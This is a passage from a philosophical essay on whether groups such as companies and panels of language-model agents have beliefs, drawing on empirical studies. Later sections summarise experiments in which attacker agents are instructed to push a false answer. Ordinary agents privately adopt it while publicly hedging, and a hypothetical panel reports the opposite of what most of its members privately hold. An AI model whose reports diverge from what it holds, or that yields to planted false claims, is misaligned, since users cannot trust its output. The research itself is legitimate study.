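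Their last experiment used a better-matched pair. They told 48 students about a stockbroker who explains that depression is a drop in activity after a setback, which gives time to reflect and change plans. He then advises investors to wait because Acme "is depressed" in one version and "is feeling depressed" in the other. The averages were 4.1 and 4.0. This counts against the idea that "feeling" always signals experience. However, a sample this small could reliably detect only a large difference, and students who accepted the broker's special meaning of "depressed" may have understood "feeling depressed" in the same way.

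### The company or the people in it

All this assumes that people take sentences about Acme to be about the company. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that people generally take such sentences to be about the members, much as Quinton proposed. If so, the ratings don't show that people think companies can believe but can't feel. "Acme is feeling excruciating pain" might sound odd only because the whole staff is unlikely to be in agony, whereas the managers quite likely expect higher profits.

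People do sometimes mean the members when they talk about a group. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which people tended to agree that a fraternity got drunk if each member got drunk in his role as a member. But Jenkins and colleagues found cases in which people clearly did not mean the members. In their study, 116 students and staff at Yale read eight short stories about groups. After each story, the researchers asked a third of the participants whether the group had a certain mental state, a third whether each member had it, and a third whether any member did.

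In one story, all the members of an organisation that campaigns against the death penalty are also interested in American history, so they set up a historical society with exactly the same membership. Participants given stories like this were much more willing to ascribe the mental state to the members than to the group. This matches Gilbert's judgement about the Food and Library Committees, although this story concerns what a group wants rather than what it believes.

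Other stories described the opposite situation. In one, a community association has to choose music for an event. Some members want punk and can't stand classical music, others feel the reverse, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, a large organisation builds a space shuttle, but nobody in it works on every part. In such stories, participants tended to agree that the group had the preference or knowledge, but were much less willing to ascribe it to any member.

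Summativists can question what this shows about belief. The association resembles the 200 people who nominated BlueBird, and saying that it "prefers" classic rock may mean only that it chose classic rock. Knowing how to build a shuttle is a skill, and skills can be divided among people more easily than beliefs. Still, these participants can't have been using the group's name merely as shorthand for its members. The simplest way to reconcile the study with Phelan, Arico and Nichols is to suppose that people usually think of the members but can think of the group when a story separates the two. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* gives further evidence that people can distinguish them, since the more mind people ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members. If a group's mind were just its members' minds, we would expect the two ascriptions to increase together.

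Jenkins and colleagues also scanned the brains of 19 people as they read about the mental states of individuals and companies. In one example, either a man named George Hailwood or United Food Corp. was sure that rutabaga production was falling. Three regions that people use to think about other people's minds were about equally active for the man and the company, and more active for both than for sentences that mentioned only statistics. The same regions responded to both when participants predicted whether the man or the company would recall contaminated asparagus. With so few participants, the study could have missed small differences, and Jenkins and colleagues admit that people may have been thinking partly about the company's members. The scans also show only how people think about companies, and people may use the same regions to think about Hamlet, who has no beliefs.

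### What the judgements are evidence of

Judgements about experience also vary between cultures. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared participants in the United States and Hong Kong. Participants in both places distinguished between groups and individuals when ascribing experiences, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong.

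Their title refers to an argument by the philosopher Ned Block. He imagined organising the people of China so that together they did what the parts of a brain do. If functionalism is true, the nation would then have mental states, including pains. This seems absurd, and many philosophers have taken that as a reason to reject functionalism. Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian reply that this reaction may partly reflect a Western habit of treating only individuals as agents, so it is poor evidence about the nature of minds. Cultural variation weakens the argument, but it doesn't show which culture is right, and participants in Hong Kong drew the distinction too.

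These studies matter most for philosophers who, like Gilbert, rely on ordinary language. The story about the historical society gives her some support that doesn't depend on her own intuitions about English. The association and shuttle cases are evidence against the claim that people always mean the members when they ascribe mental states to groups. But none of the studies can show that a company really has beliefs or lacks experiences. Participants in the Acme experiments rated how natural a sentence sounded, and a sentence can sound natural without being literally true. People who follow the financial news find "The markets are nervous" natural without inferring that the stock exchange feels anxious.

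### Who has to be conscious on each account

Suppose Acme believes its profit margin will soon increase. On summative accounts, Acme itself doesn't need to experience anything to believe this, and its members do only if individual belief requires experience. The summativist still has to explain why "Acme is experiencing great joy" would sound odd even if every director were overjoyed. One possible explanation is that a company's legal name makes us think of the organisation, while "the staff" makes us think of the people.

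On the joint-acceptance account, neither Acme nor any of its directors needs to feel that the claim is true. The directors must be able to understand the claim and express readiness to uphold it. Human directors can do this even if it requires consciousness, but that requirement would matter for a group whose members are language models.

None of the functionalist's conditions mentions experience. A sales forecast could meet them if Acme revised it in response to new orders, drew conclusions from it and used it to decide how many people to hire. Interpretationists need even less, because ascribing the belief to Acme can help us predict its hiring whether or not anyone in the company feels confident. They could also call Microsoft depressed in Knobe and Prinz's example, and mean only that the word helps predict what Microsoft will do.

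A functionalist who thought that experience was part of the role of belief would have to say what experience contributes, which is difficult because philosophers disagree about what experience causes, if it causes anything. For this reason, Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, recommends defining experience through examples of states that have it and states that lack it, rather than by its causal role. Adding experience to the functionalist's conditions would therefore add a different kind of requirement. Some philosophers think there are good reasons to do so.

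### Searle on beliefs that could become conscious

John Searle thinks that only beings with conscious minds have beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that any theory of what groups intend must place all consciousness and all intentionality (what makes a mental state about something) in individual brains. Searle accepts that people have thoughts of the form "we intend to win", but he thinks each person has such a thought in her own head, and that a brain in a vat could have one even if nobody else existed.

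In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argues that an unconscious state is a belief only if it could in principle become conscious. A sleeping accountant can therefore still believe that 7 is a prime number. Searle's reason is that we always think about things in some particular way. A woman may believe that the plumber is at the door without believing that the burglar is, even if the plumber is the burglar. He thinks facts about neurons or behaviour can't fully determine whether she is thinking of the man as the plumber or as the burglar. He concludes that her unconscious belief has a definite content only because it could cause a conscious thought with that content. Acme has no consciousness in which its sales forecast could appear, so on this view the forecast isn't Acme's belief. A director could read the forecast and consciously think that profits will rise, but that would be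 the director's thought.

Functionalists reply that causes and effects can distinguish between ways of thinking about the same thing. Suppose Acme's purchasing system lists a man as a reliable supplier, while its legal department lists him under another name as a debtor. Acme keeps ordering from him under the first name while suing him under the second, because nothing in the company has connected the two files, just as the woman has not connected the plumber with the burglar. Searle could answer that the files are about the man only because people have given the names a meaning, which leads back to the dispute over Google's mislabelled database column.

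### Theories that ground content in experience

Other philosophers give experience an even larger role. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that some mental states are about things purely because of what it is like to be in them. Many who share this view, including Uriah Kriegel, hold that everything else that is about something gets its content from such states. They point out that causes and effects often fail to determine a single content. A state caused by rabbits, for example, might be about rabbits or about rabbit-shaped surfaces, since the two always turn up together. But when someone consciously thinks about a rabbit, it seems clear to her which of these she has in mind.

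In its strictest form, the view implies that Acme has no beliefs at all if it has no experiences. It also threatens ordinary beliefs, since people are not conscious of most of what they believe at any given moment. A more moderate version allows unconscious states to get their content from conscious ones. But then Acme's forecast might get its content from the experiences of the analysts who wrote it. A defender of the moderate version has to explain why both states must belong to the same individual. She might say that people can draw on their stored beliefs in their own thinking, whereas the analysts' thoughts are not Acme's. That answer is reasonable, but it assumes that Acme has no thoughts of its own.

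Functionalists can also deny that experience alone determines what a thought is about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection of Tollefsen's to Searle. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so a brain in a vat that had never had any contact with water could not think about water. If they are right, two thoughts can feel exactly the same but be about different things. If the difference between rabbits and rabbit-shaped surfaces matters to Acme, perhaps because it sells rabbit hutches, its reaction to a shipment of cardboard rabbits will show which it had in mind.

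### Feelings among the marks of belief

Schwitzgebel offers a less demanding view in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002). He thinks that to believe something is to fit a certain pattern of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so if asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, to conclude that she needn't buy any, and to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none. The pattern includes outward behaviour, inferences and experiences, and nobody has to fit all of it. When someone fits only part of it, there may be no simple answer to whether she has the belief, but we can still describe which dispositions she has.

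Acme could fit much of the pattern for believing that profits will rise, since it tells its shareholders so and hires staff on that basis. But it will feel no surprise if profits fall. On this account Acme is at best a partial believer, and whether to call it a believer may depend on which dispositions matter for the purpose at hand. The missing feelings are irrelevant to an investor who wants to know what Acme will do next, but not to someone wondering whether she has disappointed Acme.

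Functionalists can reply that, in human beings, feelings are merely signs of belief. Surprise is a sign that someone expected something else, and Acme can show this in another way, such as by ordering a review of its forecasts. A man too exhausted to feel surprised may still have believed there was beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because the man would feel surprised if he were rested, whereas Acme never would. But this difference only shows that Acme fits the pattern less well than people do. Unlike Searle, Schwitzgebel gives no reason to think that a group without experience has no beliefs.

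### Affirming belief and denying experience

List, who understands group belief in functionalist terms, tentatively argues in his 2018 article "What is it like to be a group agent?" that organisations such as companies and courts are agents but have no experiences. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work together as a unified whole. The theory's measure of this integration, Φ, is high when the parts affect one another in ways that can't be broken down into what they do separately.

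The parts of a human brain constantly affect one another through an enormous number of connections. The members of a company exchange much less information, mostly in speech and writing, so a company's Φ is probably far lower than that of any one member's brain. According to the theory, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. If so, Acme has no experiences, although its directors do.

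The theory also shows how a system could have beliefs without having experiences. Functionalists hold that whether Acme has a belief depends on what its states do, while Tononi holds that whether it has experiences depends on how its parts are physically connected. Two systems could respond to everything in the same way and still have different values of Φ. List can therefore say that Acme really believes profits will rise but has no experiences. He adds that this affects what we owe to companies, since an agent with no experiences has a weaker claim to rights for its own sake.

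The argument depends on the theory, which is controversial. If a company's staff exchanged information quickly enough, the company's Φ would eventually exceed that of their brains. By the rule that only one of two overlapping systems can be conscious, the company would then become conscious and its employees would stop feeling anything, though they might still behave normally. List could avoid this particularly strange result by giving up the rule, and he could still say that Acme is poorly integrated, but he would then have to consider whether Acme has some faint experience.

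Schwitzgebel argues for nearly the opposite conclusion in "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious" (2015). Materialism is the view that everything, including minds, is physical. He points out that most materialists think rabbits are conscious and would accept that a clever alien with a very unusual brain could be too. He imagines squid-like aliens whose limbs can detach and communicate by flashes of light, and mammoth-like ones whose heads contain millions of insects in place of neurons. If they talked, planned and responded to the world much as we do, it would seem arbitrary to deny that they have experiences.

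He then argues that the United States has the features that lead materialists to call such creatures conscious. Its people exchange vast amounts of information, and as a country it monitors itself and its surroundings, defends its borders and pursues goals. Its people live far apart, but the squid's limbs can be far apart too. Its people are also conscious themselves, but Schwitzgebel sees no good reason why that should prevent the country from being conscious. In an example of Block's, a person's body gradually comes to consist of particles that are tiny spaceships with conscious crews. It is hard to believe that she would stop feeling pain because conscious beings were controlling her particles.

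The conclusion's absurdity isn't enough to rule it out, since Schwitzgebel argues in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* that some bizarre claim about the mind is probably true. Materialists have a better objection if they think experience depends on particular biological processes, because they can deny that the aliens are conscious until they know more about what goes on inside them. List's point about integration also still applies, because a country could exchange more information than a rabbit's brain does and still be much less unified.

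Even if Schwitzgebel is right, the feelings of the United States might be unrelated to the beliefs that newspapers ascribe to it. If radar operators report an approaching fleet and the navy puts to sea, a functionalist has good reason to say that the country believes ships are coming. She would say the same whether the country felt alarm, pleasure or nothing.

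## A panel of language models that debates and votes

A language model is a program that predicts text. It breaks a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a good model that receives "New Orleans is in" and assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and repeats. Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly. An AI agent is a language model together with software that gives it instructions, a record of what has happened so far and often tools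 such as a search engine.

Developers sometimes have several agents work on the same question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical system. Seven agents each answer a question separately and write out their reasoning. They then read other agents' answers and reasoning, and revise their own. After at most three rounds, the system outputs the most common answer.

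Like the tenure panel, this system has members, a rule for combining their opinions and an official result. But it could produce a result even if its members believed nothing, and on a summative account it would then have no belief. A summativist therefore needs to know whether the members believe what they say.

### Measuring what an agent believes

Deng and colleagues use "belief" for a probability. If an agent gives answer x to question q after writing the reasoning e, its belief is

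b = P(x | q, e)

An agent's confidence is the probability that the model gives to its answer, given the question and its own reasoning. The system ends the discussion early if more than two thirds of the agents agree and their probabilities make up more than 80 per cent of the total. Suppose five of the seven agents give the same answer with a probability of 0.9 each, and the other two disagree at 0.5 each. The five then have 4.5 out of 5.5, or 82 per cent, and the discussion ends. If the two dissenters were also at 0.9, the five would have 4.5 out of 6.3, or 71 per cent, and the discussion would continue. This resembles weighted summativism, with confidence in place of authority.

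The rule made the system slightly more accurate than earlier ones, but a number can improve accuracy without measuring belief. A model that has just written three paragraphs in favour of an answer will almost certainly give that answer, even if it would have answered differently without them. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found that once two models had stated an opinion, the probability of that opinion stayed close to the maximum and hardly moved when another agent objected.

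*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) also uses probabilities. Its 48 agents judge medical statements, such as the claim that terbutaline is a treatment for asthma. An agent's belief is the probability that its next token will be the number for "correct" or for "incorrect". The software then shows each agent which options its neighbours favour. Because the software passes on the beliefs it measures, no agent could hide its opinion as the Zuni do in Gilbert's example.

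Researchers can also write a belief into an agent's instructions. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave agents statements to believe, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and asked them to update the strengths as they debated. Outnumbered agents tended to move towards the majority's view. These statements guide what an agent argues and can change in response to arguments, as a functionalist would expect of beliefs. However, the agent defends them because it was instructed to, so it resembles the lawyer who accepts his client's innocence for the purposes of the trial.

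Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, in the numbers it calculates as it reads and writes. They say something found there resembles a belief to the extent that it meets four requirements.

- Accuracy: on questions that the model should be able to answer, most of the beliefs that researchers find this way are true.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations of claims, and don't depend on wording. A model that believes seven is larger than two should also believe that two is smaller than seven.
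- Uniformity: the same way of reading the model works for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on these beliefs when it decides what to write.

High accuracy alone does not show that a method reads a model's beliefs. One earlier method seemed to do so with an accuracy of over 80 per cent, but this fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, little better than guessing, when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Researchers can also test whether a model uses a claim by altering the model's internal numbers. If they make it represent the claim that umbrellas keep people dry as false instead of true, and it then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that would be evidence that it had been relying on the claim.

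Most of this fits the functionalist account, but the uniformity requirement is mainly for the researchers' convenience. A person whose brain stored beliefs about food and politics in different ways would still have both kinds of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal states of agents that had given in to a majority. In their main example, an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, and says Madrid. Three scripted agents all say Rome, and the agent answers again. Nobody mentions Spain or Italy. As the agent begins its second answer, a tool called the Jacobian lens lists the tokens that its internal state makes it most ready to produce.

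Depending on the model, agents switched to the majority's answer on between 8 and 90 per cent of the questions. In three of the four models, the agents that switched still had the unspoken step behind their own answer (Spain, in the example) among the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated one. The differences were 85, 22 and 24 percentage points, against 3 in the fourth model. Ni and Zou rightly call what they found a premise and not a belief. The agents also represented the step behind the majority's answer (Italy), so representing a country can't be the same as believing that the church is there. The evidence that agents used the original step is also mixed, since strengthening it inside the models made agents go back to their first answers in only two of them.

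A simpler method is to question an agent where no other agent can see its reply. Private answers are good evidence of what people believe because privacy removes most reasons to pretend, but for an agent, a promise of privacy is just more text in the prompt it responds to. The agent's answer is better evidence if it stays the same when the question is reworded and helps to predict what the agent does elsewhere, which are in effect tests of coherence and use.

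But if belief requires experience, as Searle thinks, and the agents have none, then even their most stable private answers don't express beliefs, and by correlativism the panel has no beliefs either. A summativist could still say that the people who run the panel believe its result. A functionalist would deny that belief requires experience, and the joint-acceptance account still requires only readiness from the members. We can't find out whether the agents have experiences by questioning them privately, because a model trained on human writing could describe feelings without having any.

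### False answers that agents keep to themselves

*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses private questioning to compare what agents hold with what they state. In each conversation, ten agents running on the same model spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. None, one or three of the agents were attackers instructed to keep asserting the same false answer (in this example, Orchies instead of Amsterdam). The others received no warning. After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question privately, and another language model judged whether that agent's public message had endorsed the false answer, rejected it, hedged or ignored it. The study covered six models and 143 questions, chosen so that models would almost never give the false answer without prompting.

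At the end, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer when there were no attackers, compared with 44.8 per cent with one attacker and 60.5 per cent with three. With three attackers, ordinary agents who had heard the false answer gave it in private after 51.6 per cent of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7 per cent. One agent privately answered Orchies both before and after a round in which it said only that it was striking how many of the others had come across Amsterdam.

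Agents were asked to answer the private question using both their knowledge and the discussion, so some may just have been reporting what the group had said. To check, Huang and colleagues went back to the saved conversations and asked each agent for its own view. The agents kept 86.4 per cent of their false answers. In 13.7 per cent of cases, an agent said the group had settled on the false answer but gave the true one as its own.

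The agents' private answers were also somewhat related to what they said in public. Agents that privately gave the true answer rejected the false one in 61.9 per cent of their turns and endorsed it in 2.3 per cent. Agents that privately gave the false answer rejected it in 7.4 per cent of their turns and endorsed it in 34.3 per cent. This is some evidence of both coherence and use, though it doesn't show that the agents draw further conclusions from their answers, as believers would. The gap between private answers and public statements may also be smaller than it looks, because endorsements in free conversation can be subtle and the judging model may have missed some.

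If private answers are beliefs, about four of the seven ordinary agents end up with a false belief on average when there are three attackers. A summativist who counts only those seven would often have to say that the group believes something its members seldom assert, and anyone relying on the transcript would miss that belief. It is less clear whether the attackers are members, because they take part in the discussion and might have votes, but their instructions fix what they will say.

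### Opponents who go along

Huang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which agents conformed in public but privately kept their own views. One of these, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026), looked for pluralistic ignorance, the condition of the secretly sceptical tobacco directors, among agents. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as making everyone return to the office five days a week. YS instructed 16 agents to believe privately that the policy was bad and the other four to believe that it was good. YS also told the 16 opponents that most people seemed to support the policy, and to share their thoughts while fitting in.

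In the eight models that YS tested, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents conformed. These figures include agents who took neither side, because YS scored statements by their keywords and counted neutral ones as conforming. To test whether the instruction to fit in explained the result, YS removed it, along with the sentence about what others seemed to think. Conformity fell in seven of the eight models but was still between 52 and 92 per cent.

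Pluralistic ignorance also requires members to be wrong about one another. After the discussions, YS asked opponents running on three of the models to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The right answer was 80 per cent, and the average estimates for the three models were 66, 49 and 42 per cent. On the model that averaged 66 per cent, only 15 per cent of the opponents thought they were in the minority. Most knew they were in the majority, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain why they conformed. The figures for the model that averaged 42 per cent can't all be right, because YS also reports that almost none of its agents gave an estimate below 50 per cent.

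YS then had one agent speak out against the policy. Opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48 per cent of the scenarios with GPT-4o, and in at most 26 per cent with each of the other seven models. When the dissenter instead announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of the group opposed, the figure for GPT-4o fell to 25 per cent. Such a poll should lead people to speak out if they conform only because they misjudge what the others think, so something else probably made many of these agents conform.

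It is also uncertain what the agents believed when they spoke. YS checked their private views before the discussion, but Huang and colleagues found that private answers can change within a single round. Some of the opponents who conformed may have changed their minds by then. Others may have only been playing a part, without ever believing the views their instructions gave them.

Agreement can be misleading even if no agent hides anything. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) followed groups of agents over twelve rounds. Among groups that began with conflicting answers, roughly 94 to 99 per cent of those that debated ended in unanimity, compared with about 36 per cent of those whose agents reflected instead. Debate usually spread the answer that most of the agents had started with, even when it was wrong. A unanimous panel may therefore have no better evidence for its answer than the original majority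 had. If the agents all believe the wrong answer they end up with, a summativist can say that the panel believes it too. If some have merely stopped objecting, the panel agrees less than it appears to.

### Five agents and a contract

In this invented example, a company asks a panel of five agents whether a contract allows it to cancel early. Let p be the claim that the contract allows this. Questioned privately before the debate, agents A, B and C answer p, while D and E answer not-p. In the debate, D argues confidently for not-p, E agrees, and the others give way one by one until all five say not-p. The system reports that the company can't cancel early. A researcher then questions the agents privately again, and A, B and C still answer p.

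If a majority is enough and the private answers express beliefs, then on the simple summative account the panel believes p and has reported the opposite. Correlativism alone doesn't settle the case, because some agents believe p and others believe not-p. A summativist who requires common knowledge would say that the panel believes neither p nor not-p, since A, B and C have just heard one another say not-p.

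The panel also believes p on Lackey's Group Agent Account, but only under three further assumptions. The five agents must be the operative members, which is doubtful if the company's lawyers can overrule them. Three out of five must count as a significant percentage. And the reasons of A, B and C must be compatible. For example, A and B might rely on clause 9, which allows cancellation after a year, and C on clause 14, which allows it if prices rise. An agent's written explanation may not reveal what produced its answer, but the researcher can delete clause 9 from A's copy of the contract, run the agent again from the same point and see whether its answer changes. A test like this is hard to do with a human panel.

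If the panel believes p, it has reported something it believes is false. On Lackey's definition, this is a lie only if the panel also intended to deceive, and nothing in the example suggests that A, B and C intended to mislead the company about its contract. They may have given way only because they tend to agree with others.

On the joint-acceptance account, the panel believes not-p if the agents have jointly committed to upholding it. It isn't enough for all five to say not-p. There also has to be a step such as D asking, "Shall we say that the company can't cancel?" and the others agreeing. The account also has to assume that agents can make such commitments.

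A functionalist would say that the system believes not-p if it files the report, another agent uses the report to plan next year's budget, and the system withdraws it if someone finds an amendment to the contract. An interpretationist would agree, because ascribing that belief lets us predict the budget. This assumes that the system includes the file and the budgeting agent as well as the five debaters. If the system only displays the report and shuts down, there is little reason to say that it believes anything.

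The functionalist can't ignore the private answers entirely. If the company next asks A to write to the supplier, and A drafts a notice of cancellation, then p guides part of what the system does while not-p guides the rest. The system would have no settled belief about the contract until something reconciled the letter with the budget. The voting rule matters too. If the final vote had been secret and the agents had voted as they answered in private, the system would have reported p in the file by three votes to two, and a functionalist would have ascribed the opposite belief to it, even though the agents' private answers were the same.

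### Could the agents commit themselves jointly?

For a joint commitment, each agent would have to openly express readiness to uphold a view together with the others. Openness is easy to arrange because all the agents can read the same record of the conversation. But in many debate systems, agents only give their own answers and the software counts them, so no agent expresses this readiness. An agent that wrote "I'm willing to let this stand as our answer" would come closer to doing so.

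It is easy to get agents to write expressions of readiness. Qian had committees of two or three agents discuss political and social questions, and instructed them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Across committees, 71 to 96 per cent of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, and 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Yet in over 90 per cent of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its initial one. Gilbert could accept expressions of readiness that are this easy to produce, as she does with Roz's reply to Mark. But Roz understood what she was agreeing to and could expect Mark to hold her to it. For an agent, we would want evidence that having agreed affects how it later speaks for the panel.

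Suppose the five agents have agreed to report that the contract does not allow early cancellation, and A then tells one of the company's lawyers that it does. If B replies, "We agreed to say that it doesn't," that is a rebuke like the one in the poetry group, whereas replying that A has misread clause 9 would only be a correction.

Researchers could test whether agents recognise the difference by varying the conversation. The agents could agree on a common answer or only give the same answer separately. A could speak for the panel or begin with "Personally", and either all the agents or only A could have called off the agreement. If the others complained about a broken agreement in exactly the versions where people would have grounds to, they would fit the pattern Gilbert describes. YS's experiment with a lone dissenter comes close to this test, but it measured whether other agents joined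 the dissenter, not whether they accused it of letting the group down.

Passing the test still wouldn't show that A owes the others anything. Models learn from human writing, which is full of broken promises and complaints about them, so an agent might produce the right rebuke merely by imitation. A functionalist about commitment could reply that an agreement binds agents if it reliably guides what they say and they treat it as in force until all of them give it up. Others will think that someone can be owed something only if she can be wronged, and it is hard to see how A could wrong B if B has no experiences and nothing matters to it. Gilbert says that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral, which weakens this objection, but she developed her account for people, and we can't assume that it applies to agents so unlike them.

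Memory causes a more practical problem. In Huang and colleagues' conversations, agents could see only the current round and the five before it, so by round 8 none of them could have seen an agreement made in round 2. Ni and Zou found that one of their models gave in to the majority on 8 per cent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, but on 89 per cent when they hid the answer. People also forget agreements and are still bound by them, but someone can remind them. A permanent record could do the same for agents, provided that they treated it as something they had agreed to and not just as more text. Software that stopped A from changing its answer would make A conform without putting it under any obligation.

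A defender of the joint-acceptance account could instead look for the commitment among the people who use the panel. The company's managers might agree to let the panel's answers stand as the company's view. Unlike Google's employees, they would know what they were upholding. The company would then believe that it can't cancel early, whether or not the agents can commit themselves to anything. But the belief would be the company's, not the panel's. When a board adopts a consultant's conclusion, the view is likewise the board's, whatever the consultant believes.

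## An AI system made of copies of one model with a shared memory

The five agents in the contract example had equal standing and shared only a conversation, but developers also organise agents in other ways. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised systems, in which one agent acts as a "central planner" for the whole task, from decentralised ones, in which agents interact as equals, and from hybrids of the two. In a common centralised design, a coordinating agent divides the job into parts and gives each part to another agent. These agents are often instances of one model, meaning running copies that use the same trained numbers but have separate contexts (the text each is currently working from). Since instances can't see one another's contexts, the software gives them a shared record, such as a database or a folder of notes, where they write down their findings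 and look up those of others. An instance usually shuts down when it finishes its part, but the record remains.

This design raises two difficulties that are rare in human groups. It is unclear how many members the system has, and it can store a claim that none of its running members has come across.

### Agreeing on what to keep track of

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoBel-World, a system whose agents begin by agreeing on a common set of "belief rules". It normally has two agents, Alice and Bob, and no coordinator. They work in a simulated house, and each sees only part of it. They might have to find fruit in several rooms and carry it to a bed.

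Alice starts with a description of the task and a small formal language, and drafts a list of the kinds of belief the task calls for. Bob checks the draft and says whether he is satisfied. He also suggests changes, such as adding a kind of belief Alice left out. If he isn't satisfied, Alice revises the draft and he checks it again. One of the resulting rules is "?agent BELIEVE ?object IN ?room", where the question marks stand for blanks. If Alice sees an apple in the kitchen, she fills in the blanks and records that she believes it is there. Other rules are for beliefs about beliefs. If Bob tells Alice that he has found an apple in the bedroom, she records that Bob believes there is an apple there.

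From then on, each agent keeps its own list of beliefs and updates it after every observation or message. It also predicts what the other will do, and sends a message only if it expects a serious conflict, such as both searching the same room.

Bob's "yes" is closer to an expression of readiness than anything in a debate system where software only counts answers. But all sixteen rules that Wang and colleagues print are templates, and approving them is like agreeing on the headings of a form. Alice and Bob could approve every rule and then record incompatible claims about where the apple is. On the joint-acceptance account, their agreement could at most give them a group belief about which facts matter for the task.

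The rules also limit the agents to two levels of belief, far fewer than common knowledge requires. Alice can record what Bob believes, but not what Bob believes about her beliefs.

The agents still cooperate well. With GPT-4o as the model, the pair completed 85 per cent of their deliveries in the time allowed, compared with 81 per cent for the best rival system, and their messages used 901 tokens per episode, compared with the rival's 2,512. In a set of household tasks that relied on camera images, they needed 71 steps on average, compared with 99 for the best rival. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, in an easier version of the household tasks, to see which parts mattered. The full system took 52 steps, compared with 55 when agents wrote their beliefs in ordinary language and 68 when they no longer updated their beliefs and predicted each other's plans in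 the usual way. Most of the benefit came from keeping track of the other agent, and little from the formal rules. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version in which Alice wrote the rules without Bob's review, so their results don't show that agreeing on the rules helped.

### How many members are four copies?

Suppose a haulage company uses six instances to plan its lorries' routes. Four run on model A, one on model B and one on model C. Let p be the claim that the bridge on Mill Road is closed to lorries. The four instances of A have read about the closure and believe p, while the other two have an old map and believe not-p. B's instance is the coordinator. The example assumes that language models can have beliefs, which the debating panel left unsettled.

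| Who counts as a member | Believe p | Believe not-p |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Each model | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Only the coordinator | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

A defender of the simple summative account should count each instance, rather than the model, as a member of the group. The weights that A's instances share contain nothing about a bridge that closed last week, so the model has no belief about the closure apart from theirs. Copies of one model can also disagree. In *Stream of Belief*, Yao, Dong and Du (2026) asked four copies of a model whether a network was connected, and showed each copy only some of the links. Three settled on "yes" and one on "no". If we counted models, this group would have a single member, and we couldn't say what that member believed.

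Counting instances has an awkward result. If the operator started five more copies of B and gave them the old map, seven instances would believe not-p and four would believe p, so the system would go from believing p to believing not-p. The operator could do this in seconds, whereas Philip Morris would have needed months to pack its board with believers. A summativist can reply that the new copies are new believers even though they bring no new evidence, just as four people who read the same newspaper article are four believers. Relying on one source matters to whether the group's belief is justified, and for that question it may be right to treat A's four instances as little better than one.

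Lackey should count operative members, but coordinating the others doesn't automatically make an instance operative. In the Supreme Court example, the Chief Justice had authority to assign the case, but Kagan's text became the Court's opinion. If B's instance only assigns tasks and the software settles disagreements by majority vote, all six instances are operative and the system believes p. If B's instance writes the final route plan whatever the others report, it is the only operative member and the system believes not-p. To identify the operative members, Lackey would need to know how the system settles disagreements, whatever its developers call the agents.

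Under weighted summativism, the system's own rules determine how much each instance's opinion counts. If every instance has one vote, p wins by four to two. If the developers give each model one vote and divide it among its instances, each copy of A has a quarter of a vote and p loses by two to one. This is a sensible answer when such rules exist, but in some systems the last instance to edit the record overwrites what was there, and nobody has decided how much any instance's opinion should count.

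Membership also changes from minute to minute. A committee still has members after it adjourns, but a system whose instances have all shut down has none until the next job starts. Any summative account that counts only running instances therefore implies that the system believes nothing between jobs, even if the record contains everything it needs for tomorrow's routes.

### An entry that no running instance has read

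Suppose an instance reads the council's notice, writes "Mill Road bridge closed to lorries until March" in the record, and shuts down. Six new instances are now running, and none of them has the entry in its context or has learned of the closure some other way. Does the system believe that the bridge is closed?

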